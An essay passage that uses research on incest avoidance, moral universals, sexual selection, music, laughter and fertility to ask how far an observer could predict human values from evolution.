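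Until the middle of the twentieth century, many Chinese families adopted a girl, often a baby, and raised her as their son's future wife. The couple were not related, but they grew up like brother and sister. In *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, the American anthropologist Wolf calls this a minor marriage, as opposed to a major marriage, in which the couple usually met on their wedding day. When he began fieldwork in northern Taiwan in the late 1950s, nearly half of the women over thirty had married in the minor way.

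Taiwan's Japanese colonial government had made households report every birth, adoption, marriage and divorce, and Wolf used its registers to reconstruct more than 20,000 marriages. Women adopted early had 40 percent lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. He also asked the relatives and neighbours of 551 women about affairs. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had one.

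The effect depended on when the couple first met. This table gives some of his figures for minor marriages. The last column subtracts five births for every divorce, his rough estimate of how many children a divorce prevented.

| Wife's age when she met her husband | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | The same, adjusted for divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
| 3 | 229 | 167 |
| 6 | 235 | 194 |
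| 9 | 266 | 248 |
| 12 | 274 | 251 |

The husband's age mattered much less. If the girl arrived as a baby, it made almost no difference whether the boy was one or seven. But about 5 percent of wives had joined the family before their husbands were born, and fertility in those marriages was also low (193 births per 1,000 years of marriage, compared with 180 when the wife was the baby). Wolf concludes that males and females are equally sensitive to growing up together, and that the effect depends on the age of the younger partner when they meet.

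Wolf isn't sure what the children are responding to. One colleague suggested that babies who feed at the same woman's breast come to smell alike. Another pointed out that from about age three children prefer to play with their own sex, so a girl who arrives later plays less with her future husband. Wolf thinks that a small child becomes attached to an older one who looks after it, and that this attachment excludes sexual desire. An observer who reasoned from the dangers of inbreeding could predict that people respond to some sign of kinship, but would have no obvious way to choose between these three explanations.

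### Disputes over the marriages

Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, doubt that these marriages failed because of sexual aversion. The adoption may have traumatised the girls, or they may have resented the son because the family treated him better. Major marriages also brought more wealth, ceremony and status. Shor and Simchai give smaller differences for minor marriages in general, with major marriages producing 25 percent more children and minor ones ending in divorce 2.5 times as often.

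Low status can't explain why the wife's age on arrival mattered, since every couple in the table had a minor marriage. Bad treatment might explain it, because girls who arrived younger endured it for longer. But among wives who arrived as babies, those whose husbands were eight to ten years old at the time had more children than most of the others. These girls had lived in the household just as long, but the boys were already at school and probably played with them less. This favours Westermarck, although the evidence is thin. Fertility was low again where the husband had been eleven or twelve, and Wolf disregards those figures because they come from so few marriages.

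Shor and Simchai also object that less attraction isn't the same as aversion, and this is harder to answer. Couples in minor marriages still had quite a lot of children. Births and divorces are also only indirect evidence of the aversion Westermarck claimed, since a couple might have few children for many reasons besides their feelings about sex.

The other famous case has the same problem. On Israel's communal farms, the kibbutzim, children of about the same age used to grow up together in a children's house. In 1971 Joseph Shepher reported that they hardly ever married each other. Shor and Simchai interviewed people who had grown up this way and found that many had been attracted to members of their group, while few described any aversion. They think people held back mainly because a love affair could damage a small, close group that nobody had chosen to join. Other sociologists replied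 that these findings support Westermarck, which Shor and Simchai (2012) deny.

The kibbutz is not a very good test of either view, because the children had different mothers, whom they saw every day, so the signs of kinship were mixed. Asking people about their feelings is a more direct measure than counting marriages, but adults may not remember accurately whom they found attractive at fifteen. Growing up together probably reduces attraction on average, but the evidence that it usually produces disgust is weaker.

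### Helping, disgust and moral judgement

Lieberman and colleagues tested a more detailed prediction in ordinary brothers and sisters. They reasoned that the best sign of a sibling in the ancestral environment was seeing your own mother care for a newborn baby. Only the older child can see this, so the younger one needs another sign, and the researchers proposed the number of years the two lived together before adulthood. If the brain combines these signs into a single estimate of relatedness, the same signs should affect both how much people help a sibling and how much the thought of sex with that sibling disgusts them.

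More than 600 people took part, most of them around the age of twenty. Some reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. Others rated or ranked their disgust at sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked how wrong 19 acts were, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister they did not know. The table shows how strongly each response correlated with the number of years together, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one.

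| Response | Had not seen their mother care for the newborn sibling | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Disgust at sexual contact (ranked) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sex (rated, men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Condemning incest between strangers | 0.38 | −0.01 |

The number of years people had lived together made a difference only if they lacked the better sign. People who had it were helpful and averse no matter how long they had lived together. Without it, the same effect took an average of 14 to 18 years of living together.

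People who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex thought incest between people they didn't know was more wrong. Living with a sibling of the same sex had no such effect, so the result is hard to explain by stable or traditional families teaching stricter morals.

However, the first figure for moral judgement came from only 47 people and the second from 27, and in one of the tests the difference between the two figures could easily have been due to chance. Lieberman and colleagues mostly used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant. They also did not observe any mothers with babies, but assumed that participants had seen this if they had lived with the sibling from its birth and were certain that they had the same mother. They acknowledge that some other factor closely associated with the two signs could be responsible.

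If people respond to signs of kinship rather than to kinship itself, they should respond wrongly when the signs are misleading. The Taiwanese couples are one example, and step-siblings and adopted siblings are another. Lieberman and colleagues found that the longer people had lived with an older step-sibling or adopted sibling, the more they helped that sibling and the more disgust they felt at the idea of sex with them, even though they knew they weren't related.

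The researchers conclude that living together overrides what people believe about their relatives. This seems too strong, since it rests on 22 pairs of siblings for helping and 16 for disgust. In the larger group of younger siblings, those who believed an older brother or sister was a full sibling helped them more, even after the researchers allowed for the years together. The belief made no difference to sexual aversion. Perhaps people can choose to be generous to a relative they have just discovered, while sexual attraction is outside their control.

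An observer who expected people to value shared genes would be somewhat wrong about families. A man who learns at forty that his brother was adopted doesn't usually stop loving him. The man cares about the person he grew up with, and selection favoured such attachments because people who grew up together were usually relatives.

People can feel an aversion without condemning others who don't share it. The anthropologist James Frazer asked why societies would forbid something that nobody wants to do. Wolf (1970), in *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction*, argued that the incest taboo doesn't forbid anything people's feelings incline them to do. Lieberman and colleagues treat the moral judgement as a by-product of personal disgust. But people are disgusted by many foods that they are happy for others to eat. So even if Westermarck was right about brothers and sisters, an observer would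 need to know more than this to predict a rule against incest.

### Seven rules derived from cooperation

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tried to derive many moral rules at once. They argued that morality is a set of solutions to the problems of cooperation, which game theorists study as situations where both sides can gain. The seven solutions are to help your family, be loyal to your group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide disputed things fairly, and respect what others already possess. They predicted that people everywhere would think these behaviours good.

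Helping family follows from Hamilton's rule, and respect for possession follows from a model of conflict. In an invented example, two equally strong people want a fruit tree worth 4 units to each, and the loser of a fight over it loses 10. If they always fight, each wins half the time and averages (4 − 10)/2, or −3. If everyone leaves the tree to whoever found it first, each person is first half the time and averages 2. Someone who attacks regardless would get 4 when first, because the other gives way, and an average of −3 when second, because the owner fights back. That averages 0.5 overall, so even a selfish person does better by respecting possession.

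The calculation for a single encounter would come out the same if everyone left the tree to whoever arrived second. Such a rule would be tiresome in practice, because the tree would change owners whenever somebody new arrived, and few animals seem to follow one. Someone deriving moral rules from game theory has to add facts about how people live to exclude it, and anyone who does so already knows that humans respect property.

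To test the prediction, Curry and colleagues took descriptions of ethics in 60 societies from a large archive of anthropologists' reports. They noted where a passage mentioned one of the seven behaviours and whether the society considered it good or bad. The societies considered the behaviour good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of the owner. Most of the seven rules appeared in most of the societies, and they appeared in every region of the world.

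In *Moral Universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the study to another 196 societies, making 256 in all. They compiled a dictionary of words associated with each rule and had a computer count those words in reports on the added societies. Again they found most of the rules in most societies, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food. They also checked the computer's counts against the earlier hand coding. Counting words works well for finding out whether a people's morals concern brothers or courage, but it gives only a rough idea of what those morals require.

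The theory would have failed under the original method if many societies had thought it wrong to help relatives or return favours, and some anthropologists have claimed that moral codes vary almost without limit. But it is hard to imagine how a society that despised all seven could have lasted. Someone who had never heard of evolution might also predict that people will praise whatever makes it easier to live together. The result is therefore strong evidence against extreme relativism, but much weaker evidence for an evolutionary explanation over a cultural one.

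The method couldn't show that the list was incomplete, because the coders looked only for the seven rules. A society that thought it wrong to eat pork, or to neglect the dead, would have scored the same as one that didn't. So the study supports the claim that cooperation is generally thought good, but it doesn't test the claim that morality consists of cooperation.

The list also doesn't show which rule should take priority when two conflict. A judge whose brother is on trial can help his family or treat both sides fairly. Nearly everyone approves of both, but societies differ over which should come first, and Curry and colleagues expect such differences. As with food, how people rank their values is harder to predict than which values they hold.

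Some important values are missing from the seven. Many people think that the suffering of a stranger on another continent matters as much as a neighbour's. Jains try not to harm even insects. Chickens can't return favours, and most people who campaign for better treatment of chickens have nothing to gain from it. Darwin noticed the problem. He wrote that social feelings extend only to members of the same association, not to a whole species, and he called kindness to animals one of the most recent moral acquisitions.

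Evolution could still explain concern for outsiders. Crying and wounds may evoke sympathy regardless of whose they are, just as a shared childhood evokes affection for a brother. Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning extends concern to outsiders, because once people have to justify their conduct to others in their group, they find it hard to say why outsiders shouldn't count. An observer could use either explanation to predict that concern might spread, but human history contains so much cruelty to outsiders that the opposite prediction would have seemed at least as sensible.

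### Whether prediction undermines a value

An observer might correctly predict that people will think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. That wouldn't establish whether people actually owe their children more, although some philosophers think that the evolutionary explanation of such beliefs gives us a reason to doubt them.

Sharon Street (2006) made the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Realists about value think that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone feels or believes. Street assumes that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and asks how this influence relates to those independent truths.

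A realist could answer that selection has pushed human values in directions unrelated to moral truth. It would then be an astonishing coincidence if those values had ended up near the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course.

The realist could instead answer that selection favoured ancestors who recognised what was good. Street thinks this is a poor scientific hypothesis because a simpler one explains the same facts. Parents who felt that they ought to look after their children had more children who survived, and would have done so whether or not the feeling was correct. Seeing a lion that was really there gave an ancestor an obvious advantage, but it is much less clear what anyone would have gained from being right about what is good, apart from the behaviour that the belief produced.

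Street concludes that realism is false and that value depends on the attitudes of creatures who value things. If she is right, Darwin's thinking bees need not be mistaken. If realists are right that selection or reason leads intelligent creatures towards moral truth, different species should come to agree, as Sidgwick expected of his superior bee. An observer could then predict some of a creature's values by working out what is right.

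David Enoch (2010) replied for the realists that our evolved values could match moral truth without anyone detecting that truth. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of our values will be roughly correct, and this is no coincidence, because selection makes creatures value what helps them survive. Critics object that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is the kind of belief that Street's argument casts doubt on. Realists answer that we can't defend eyesight without relying on our eyes either. The dispute is then about whether we are entitled to trust our basic value judgements until someone shows that they are wrong, and evolutionary theory can't settle that.

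Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) accept that evolution undermines the belief that we owe more to our relatives. But they think it does not undermine the principle that everyone's good matters equally. That principle seems to have offered no reproductive advantage, so they suggest that people discovered it by reasoning. On their view, the failure of the theory of morality as cooperation to explain this principle is a clue that the principle is true.

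Guy Kahane (2014) pointed out that caring equally about everyone's good requires some idea of what is good for them, such as that suffering is bad for them. Selection explains the belief that suffering is bad very well, so if evolutionary explanations undermine beliefs, they should undermine this one too. Culture or misfiring sympathy might also explain a value that gave our ancestors no advantage, so the lack of an advantage hardly shows that the value is true. Whoever is right, the observer's prediction that people would favour their children is still correct.

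### Minds that nobody has seen

So far the observer has tried to predict values we already know. A few writers have tried to infer the values of creatures nobody has met, so they could not rely on hindsight.

Todd and Miller (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argue that intelligent aliens will have faced many of the same problems as animals on Earth. Food, for instance, tends to come in patches wherever living things reproduce locally. An animal does best by staying in a patch until it is finding less there than it could expect, on average, by moving on. People follow this rule quite closely when they play a computer game about fishing in a series of ponds, and people search their memories in a similar way. Asked to name animals, they list several big cats, run out, and switch to pets. Todd and Miller think that alien minds may also have built abstract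 thought out of older ways of searching for food.

Todd and Miller make similar predictions about disgust and mating. Complex bodies attract parasites everywhere, so aliens should find signs of infection disgusting. Aliens that reproduce sexually should be choosy about their mates and impressed by signs of intelligence in them. They limit these predictions to minds that evolved naturally and have not yet redesigned themselves or built artificial minds.

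All of Todd and Miller's evidence comes from life on one planet, and most of their predictions are about kinds of feeling rather than particular likes and dislikes. An alien may well feel disgust, but nobody can say whether roses or rotten meat would cause it. Todd and Miller are much less confident about alien ethics, including whether aliens would be kind to us, than they are that aliens would know when to leave a patch of food. They warn that our highest moral ideals might repel aliens, who might also find it foolish to share information in ways we consider generous. They therefore want a worldwide moratorium on sending messages into space, at least until the risks are better understood.

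Caspar Oesterheld (2017) had a different reason for wanting to know what distant creatures value. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from the possibility that the universe is so large that it contains many beings who reason as we do but are too far away ever to contact. Suppose we could use some spare resources to produce either 3 units of what we value or 10 units of what a distant civilisation values, and that civilisation has the same choice in reverse. Each gets 3 units if both serve themselves, but 10 if both serve each other. If the two reason alike, they will probably choose alike, so Oesterheld argues that each should serve the other. Many decision theorists reject this step because our choice doesn't cause theirs.

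Even those who accept Oesterheld's argument need to know what the distant beings want. He looks for clues in biological and cultural evolution and in what humans value, but he has to leave most human values aside. Someone who cares only about her own children, for example, gains nothing from what happens in another galaxy. The relevant values are those that apply to events anywhere, such as wanting less suffering, and people may want different things for distant places than for their own surroundings. The argument also concerns only beings who would accept it, and they may not be typical of their species. Hamilton's rule is therefore little help to Oesterheld, because the values it predicts best are ones that nobody in another galaxy can help satisfy.

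## Ornament, music and humour

Caring for a sister's children has an obvious reproductive use, but a peacock's train doesn't seem to have one. The train takes a lot of energy to grow and makes the bird clumsier. People similarly spend a lot of time on music and jokes, which don't provide food. An observer who listed what human ancestors needed would probably leave out music and jokes.

Darwin explained the peacock's train by mate choice. If peahens prefer ornamented males, ornaments can spread even when they make survival harder. According to *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds*, he regarded these preferences as truly aesthetic and thought that the ornament and the taste for it evolved together. But he couldn't explain why peahens had the taste to begin with.

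### How a preference reinforces itself

The biologist Ronald Fisher suggested an answer. Suppose a few females in a bird species happen to prefer males with longer tails. They mate with long-tailed males, and their chicks tend to inherit genes for long tails from the father and genes for the preference from the mother, though only sons grow the long tails and only daughters act on the preference. The two sets of genes therefore occur together more often than they would by chance.

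Because some females prefer long tails, the long-tailed sons then attract more mates, and they pass on both the tail and the preference. More females in the next generation prefer long tails, so a long tail becomes a bigger advantage. A female also gains by choosing a long-tailed mate, since her sons will be attractive. As *On the evolutionary origins of differences in sexual preferences* explains, the tail keeps growing until the harm to survival cancels the benefit in mating. Biologists call this runaway selection, and it doesn't require the tail to be useful for anything else.

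Russell Lande turned Fisher's idea into a mathematical model in 1981. In the notation of *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, slightly simplified, the population can come to rest wherever

$$z = \theta + \frac{b}{c}\,y.$$

Here *z* is the average tail length, *θ* is the best length for survival, and *y* is the females' average preference, which is positive if they like long tails and negative if they like short ones. The strength of sexual selection is *b*, and the strength of natural selection against unsuitable tails is *c*. In an invented example, *θ* is 20 centimetres and *b*/*c* is one half. The average tail length then settles at 20 centimetres if *y* is 0, 40 centimetres if *y* is 40, and 10 centimetres if *y* is −20.

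All of these are resting points, and natural selection doesn't favour one over another. Where a population ends up depends on where it started and on chance changes, but if the two sets of genes are linked too closely, it won't come to rest. Suppose that *b* is 1, *c* is 2, and each extra centimetre of tail comes with an increase of 0.5 in the preference. The extra centimetre then adds 0.5 to the pull towards longer tails and 2 to the pull back, so tail length settles. If the preference increased by 3 instead, the pull towards longer tails would be stronger than the pull back, and tails would keep getting longer.

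This limits what the observer can infer, because two populations with the same food, predators and climate could end up preferring different tails. Someone who knew that females choose their mates could predict that males in many species will have burdensome ornaments, but predicting which ornaments would require knowing which preferences happened to be common thousands of generations ago.

The model also allows short tails as easily as long ones, but when Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013) reviewed experiments on mate choice in *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection*, they found very few reduced ornaments. Some traits can't shrink, such as a patch of colour on a bird that would otherwise have none, but many others could and hardly any have. They favour the explanation that larger ornaments work better as signals. An observer who also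 knew this fact about perception could at least predict that ornaments will usually be big.

### Ornaments as signs of health

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that ornaments attract mates because they show vigour. Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Darwin Versus Wallace*, write that most evolutionary psychologists side with Wallace, although the evidence connecting attractive traits with good health is mixed. They suggest taking runaway selection more seriously and treating it as the default explanation. The handicap principle, a version of Wallace's view, holds that an ornament is a reliable sign of quality *because* it is wasteful. A sickly peacock, for example, couldn't sustain a magnificent train.

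Marion Petrie's research on peacocks is the best-known support for the idea that the train signals genetic benefits. In 1994 she reported an experiment that assigned peahens to males at random and raised the chicks under the same conditions. The chicks of males with larger eyespots on their trains grew faster and survived better. But Mariko Takahashi and colleagues (2008) watched a population of peafowl in Japan for seven years and found no sign that peahens preferred males with more elaborate trains. *A long tail of truth and beauty* (2025) rejects both the handicap principle and Fisher's account for the peacock. It argues, among other things, that every male grows a train with eyespots, so there are no cheats for a handicap to expose.

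If Wallace was right, the observer can predict more. Females should prefer whatever an unhealthy male can't produce, so they should like bright colours and tireless displays more than dull or feeble ones. But a long tail, a loud song and an energetic dance would all show whether a male is healthy. The observer could therefore predict how females will rank males with the same kind of ornament, but would have to guess which ornament the species has.

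### Ornaments that never existed

Under both explanations, a preference can exist before the ornament does. *The Mate Selection Trapdoor* (Nautilus, 2017) describes such preferences as hidden because no male yet has the trait that would reveal them. Researchers can look for them by giving animals ornaments that their species never had.

In *A Taste for the Beautiful*, Burley and Symanski (1998) put artificial crests on some birds of two Australian grassfinch species, one of them the zebra finch, and let others choose between possible mates. Neither species has a crest, nor do any of their relatives. Birds of both species preferred members of the opposite sex with white crests, but not with crests of the other colours tried. The preference was just as strong in the longest experiment, which lasted 12 weeks. Burley and Symanski suggest that many ornaments begin by appealing to birds that already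 have a preference like this, and only later come to indicate health.

Nothing known about how the finches live would have led anyone to predict a preference for white crests. But the result may be less secure than it looks. In the 1980s Nancy Burley also reported that red leg bands make male zebra finches much more attractive. The Scientist's *Replication Failures Highlight Biases in Ecology and Evolution Science* describes how later data cast doubt on those findings. Daiping Wang, Wolfgang Forstmeier and colleagues (2018) fitted coloured bands to 730 birds in eight experiments and found that the colour made no difference to how well they reproduced. This doesn't refute the crest experiment, but it is a good reason to repeat it.

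Zebra finches can also learn to like an ornament. *Sex-Specific Audience Effect in the Context of Mate Choice in Zebra Finches* cites an experiment in which neither sex had a hidden preference for mates with a red feather on the forehead. But females spent more time near males with the feather after watching another female with such a male. Chicks raised among adults in striped white crests later preferred mates whose crests had stripes in the same direction. So even an observer who knew all of a finch's hidden preferences would need to know who raised it to predict which ornaments it would like.

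### A frog's ear and a frog's choice

Michael Ryan's work on frogs is the most famous evidence for hidden preferences and a good test of how much an observer could learn from the nervous system. Male túngara frogs in Central America attract females with a whine, a falling note that lasts about a third of a second. They can add up to seven short, higher-pitched sounds called chucks. Females choose a whine with chucks over a plain one about 84 percent of the time. *The mystery of language evolution* notes that chucks also attract frog-eating bats.

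Ryan and Stanley Rand played females of a related species their own males' calls, with and without added túngara frog chucks. Males of that species never chuck, but the females preferred the calls with chucks. Ryan and Rand concluded that the preference was older than the chuck and that the first túngara males to chuck had exploited it. The preference may come from the frogs' ears, which have one organ for low sounds and another for high ones. A whine mainly stimulates the first, while a whine with a chuck stimulates both. Someone who had examined the ear might have guessed that females would prefer calls with a high note at the end.

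The guess fails for a more distant relative. Tárano and Ryan (2002), in *No pre-existing biases for heterospecific call traits in the frog Physalaemus enesefae*, caught females in Venezuela and placed each one between two loudspeakers. One played a normal call and the other played the same call with an addition from another species, such as a chuck. At least 20 females took each test. They showed no preference for the additions, and females who heard the same pair again often switched their choice. Yet this species' organ for high sounds is tuned much like the túngara frog's.

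In *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, Ron (2008) disputes even the original case. He tested females of three species whose males don't chuck, including the one Ryan and Rand used, and combined the results with earlier ones to reconstruct how the preference evolved. He concluded that the chuck and the preference for it evolved together, more than once, as one would expect if Fisher or Wallace was right. He also found that a call that stimulates the ear more isn't always more attractive, and suspects the choice depends on processing deeper in the brain.

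Nobody has found that processing yet. *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* examined eleven regions of the túngara frog's brain that respond to calls. The researchers expected at least some of these regions to respond more to a whine with chucks than to a whine alone, but none did. The researchers may have played the calls for so long that every region reached its maximum response.

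The hummingbird's sugar receptor reveals most of what the bird will find sweet, but a frog's ear is a much poorer guide to preference, because females are indifferent to many sounds they can hear. Even a well-established preference may not predict what a frog does outside the laboratory. *Variation in sexual signals and defensive strategies elicits receiver-dependent shifts in attractiveness* (2025) reports that when biting midges were also able to take part, the number of chucks had no direct effect on the choices of either female frogs or bats.

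### What people like to listen to

People share some of these preferences. For *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, James, Woolley and colleagues (2026) had 4,196 people play an online game. The players heard pairs of sounds made by 16 species, including frogs, birds, crickets and a monkey, and said which they liked more. Earlier experiments had established which sound in each of the 110 pairs the animals preferred. People agreed with the animals 56.4 percent of the time when the animals' preference was at least two to one, and 59.5 percent of the time when it was at least three to one.

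These figures are only slightly better than chance. But people who heard the same pair twice made the same choice only 63 percent of the time, so even a perfect predictor of their tastes couldn't have been right much more than three quarters of the time. People agreed with animals most about added trills, clicks and chucks, and about lower-pitched calls. They disagreed with zebra finches, preferring the songs of males raised with nobody to teach them.

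Ryan, who also worked on this study, thinks humans and other animals agree because their nervous systems have kept many of the same basic features. In UT Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?*, he says "a neuron is a neuron, whichever animal you find it in". If he is right, an observer could predict a little about human taste by studying other animals, without knowing what human ancestors needed. But James and colleagues found no single feature of the sounds that predicted both human and animal choices, so the observer would have to assume that humans share the animals' preferences without knowing why.

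Researchers disagree about why people make music. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Steven Pinker called it "auditory cheesecake". People didn't evolve a taste for cheesecake, but it combines sugar, fat and other things they did evolve to enjoy. He argued that music likewise combines sounds that trigger responses which evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech and hearing emotion in a voice. On this view, music is a by-product of those responses and a superstimulus, meaning that it triggers them more strongly than the sounds they evolved to detect.

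Two papers published together in 2021 give rival accounts of why music evolved. Samuel Mehr and colleagues argue in *Origins of Music in Credible Signaling* that it evolved to convey information that is hard to fake. A group that sings and dances in time must have practised together, so its performance shows outsiders how well its members cooperate. A parent who sings to a baby shows the baby that the parent is paying attention. Patrick Savage and colleagues argue in *Music as a Coevolved System for Social Bonding* that making music together creates bonds between people, and that people invented musical customs which then changed the selection pressures on their descendants. Mehr and colleagues object that performing together reveals bonds that people have already formed in other ways.

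These theories make somewhat different predictions about which kinds of music should exist everywhere. Mehr and colleagues would expect lullabies and group performances. Darwin, who thought human music began as courtship, might have expected love songs to be the most recognisable. In 2019 Mehr and other colleagues found reports of music in all 315 societies they checked. Lidya Yurdum and colleagues (2023) then played unfamiliar songs to more than 5,000 people, who between them spoke 31 languages. The listeners could identify dance songs, lullabies and healing songs, but not love songs.

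This slightly favours signalling over courtship. Lullabies may sound alike because quiet, slow singing calms babies, which parents could discover without any special adaptation. They are also not universal. Manvir Singh and Kim Hill (2025) reported that the Northern Ache of Paraguay neither dance nor sing lullabies, although adults still sing. They probably lost both customs when their population shrank, which suggests that parents need to learn from others to sing to their babies.

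The details of music vary even more. Savage and colleagues (2015) compared 304 recordings from around the world and found many features that were common in every region, such as a regular beat, but none that appeared in every recording. Josh McDermott and colleagues (2016) played chords to the Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon and don't traditionally sing in harmony. The Tsimane' found the chords that Western listeners call dissonant as pleasant as consonant ones. An observer might have foreseen drumming and lullabies, but a preference for consonant chords seems to depend on what people grew up hearing.

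### An alien at the cinema

The Tsimane' did share one preference with Western listeners: they liked the sound of laughter more than the sound of gasps. Yudkowsky uses laughter as an example of something an alien might never understand. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines an alien watching the Marx Brothers with no idea why anybody would want to, and says better jokes wouldn't help. He adds that we shouldn't pity the alien, since we have never "antled", his invented word for something humans don't experience.

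Yudkowsky's explanation is that we understand other people by using our own brains as a model of theirs, which works only if the other brain is similar. He also rejects the argument that any mind able to build complex machines must have something like emotions, because natural selection builds complex machines and has no emotions.

Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams argue in *Inside Jokes* (2011) that humour is the brain's reward for catching its own mistaken assumptions. Their theory doesn't imply that every intelligent creature needs a sense of humour. People usually check their tax returns for mistakes without enjoying it, and another creature could correct all its mistakes that way.

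Yudkowsky is probably right that some minds would have no humour. This doesn't show that an observer couldn't predict humour in humans, because the observer can reason about human ancestors instead of imagining itself in their place. The most promising way to predict it starts with play. Young mammals chase and wrestle for fun, and selection favoured this because it is practice for fighting and escaping. But a play fight looks a lot like a real one, and both animals may get hurt if either misunderstands, so they benefit from a signal that the fight isn't serious.

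Many animals have such signals. Dogs bow, chimpanzees pant, and young rats chirp at a pitch too high for people to hear. Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf found that rats also chirp when tickled. Sasha Winkler and Greg Bryant (2021) found reports of sounds made during play in 65 species, most of them mammals. On this theory, which is at least ninety years old, laughter is the human play signal.

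One recent proposal is that an old part of the brain, below the cortex, triggers laughter when it receives some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety. Tickling fits this well. A hand at your neck is alarming, but you know it's a friend's. You would scream if it were an attacker's, and your own hand can't startle you. In a joke, the listener switches quickly between two ways of seeing a situation, one alarming or embarrassing and the other harmless. Because the body takes a second or two to calm down, the signals of danger and safety overlap.

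The proposal explains a lot, but it is rather easy to adjust to fit objections. One critic described a pedestrian who steps into the road and is saved by a driver's brakes. The pedestrian goes from danger to safety, yet nobody laughs. The reply was that the pedestrian stays frightened for minutes afterwards and so doesn't feel safe. An earlier version also required company, because people laugh about thirty times as often with others as alone. The proposer dropped this condition after realising that it seemed to predict that autistic people would hardly ever laugh. These responses are reasonable, but they fit the theory to facts that everyone already knew. No one has yet found brain cells that carry out the proposed process.

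Robert Provine's observations are better evidence for the link with play. He and his assistants recorded what people said just before somebody laughed in ordinary conversation. Only 10 to 20 percent of the remarks were even slightly funny, and the rest were like "I'll see you guys later!" This fits the prediction that laughter signals friendly intentions, and would surprise someone who knew laughter only from comedies.

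An observer who knew that humans are mammals with long childhoods could predict that the young play and have a signal for it. If the observer also knew how other apes play, it could guess that the signal sounds like panting. It would have much more trouble predicting that adults would laugh at words, or pay strangers to make them laugh. What people find funny also changes, and many people are now somewhat baffled by the Marx Brothers. A joke wears out when people have heard it too often, and once an audience expects a punchline, a comedian can get a laugh by leaving it out.

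## Status, sex and the number of children

Every ancestor of every living person had children, so an interest in sex is probably the easiest human taste to predict. An observer who knew how small human groups work could also predict a desire for status and resources, because a respected man has friends who share food with him and take his side in a fight. Two anthropologists found that status increases a man's number of children mainly by helping him marry a younger wife and recruit allies (described in Andrea Estrada, 2010, *UCSB Anthropologists Examine Relationship Between Social Status and Fertility*).

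These predictions are correct, but a further prediction, that the people with the most status and money will have the most children, fits some societies better than others. In many pre-industrial societies, rich men did have more children than poor ones. But Daniel Vining's *Social versus reproductive success* (1986) reviewed evidence that in modern societies wealthier and more successful people tended to have fewer. Vining called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection. He took the field's basic assumption to be that individuals use favourable conditions to leave more copies of their genes. Rich people in rich countries had the most favourable conditions in history but were not doing this.

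### Potential children

Vining compared people's success with their number of children. Daniel Pérusse's *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993) also looked at sex lives. Pérusse surveyed a representative sample of French-Canadian men and, like others before him, found no correlation between a man's status and his number of children. He then estimated how many children each man would have fathered if nobody had used contraception.

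The estimate depends on how many partners a man had and how often he had sex with each. If *p* is the chance that a single act leads to conception, and he had sex *n* times with a particular woman, the chance that she would have conceived is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Adding these chances over all his partners gives his potential conceptions:

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p)^{n_i}\right].$$

Suppose *p* is 3 percent. A man who has sex 100 times in a year with his wife scores 0.95, while a man who has sex the same number of times, but divided equally among four women, scores 2.1. A woman who is already pregnant can't conceive again, so sex with a new partner adds much more to the score than sex again with the same one.

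Status correlated strongly with this estimate and accounted for as much as 62 percent of the differences between men. Pérusse concluded that high-status men would still have more children than other men if contraception and monogamy didn't prevent it. On this view, modern men pursue the same things as their ancestors did, but high status no longer brings them more children.

The weakness is that the men reported their own sex lives. In most surveys, men claim more female partners on average than women claim male ones, which can't be true of a whole population. The formula is also sensitive to exaggeration. If a man truthfully reports having sex 50 times with one woman and invents ten times with another, his calculated potential conceptions rise by a third. This would create a false correlation only if high-status men exaggerated more than others, but they may well do so.

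A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes people would have the same sex lives without contraception. Many of the women might have refused if they had risked pregnancy, and some of the men would have been more careful. So Pérusse's result is good evidence that status helps men find sexual partners, but weaker evidence about how many children they would have without contraception.

### What contraception changed

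For most of human history, people who wanted sex usually had children whether or not they planned to. Parents then looked after their babies because they were attached to them. A separate wish to have many children would have added little to these two motives, so selection may not have strengthened it much. Modern contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without conceiving, much as sucralose lets them enjoy sweetness without the calories.

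Human behaviour fits this account better than it fits a desire for as many descendants as possible. A man with that desire would be eager to donate to a sperm bank, since he could father dozens of children whom other people would raise, but many sperm banks have to pay donors. Some people want children for their own sake, and couples who can't conceive often spend a lot of money on treatment. But most of these people want only one or two children, and stop once they have them.

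Contraception explains how people avoid having children, but not why they want to. In France, birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill, and couples relied mostly on withdrawal. They must have had some reason to want smaller families. An observer who foresaw contraception would still have to work out what people wanted that competed with having children.

### Does counting children test anything?

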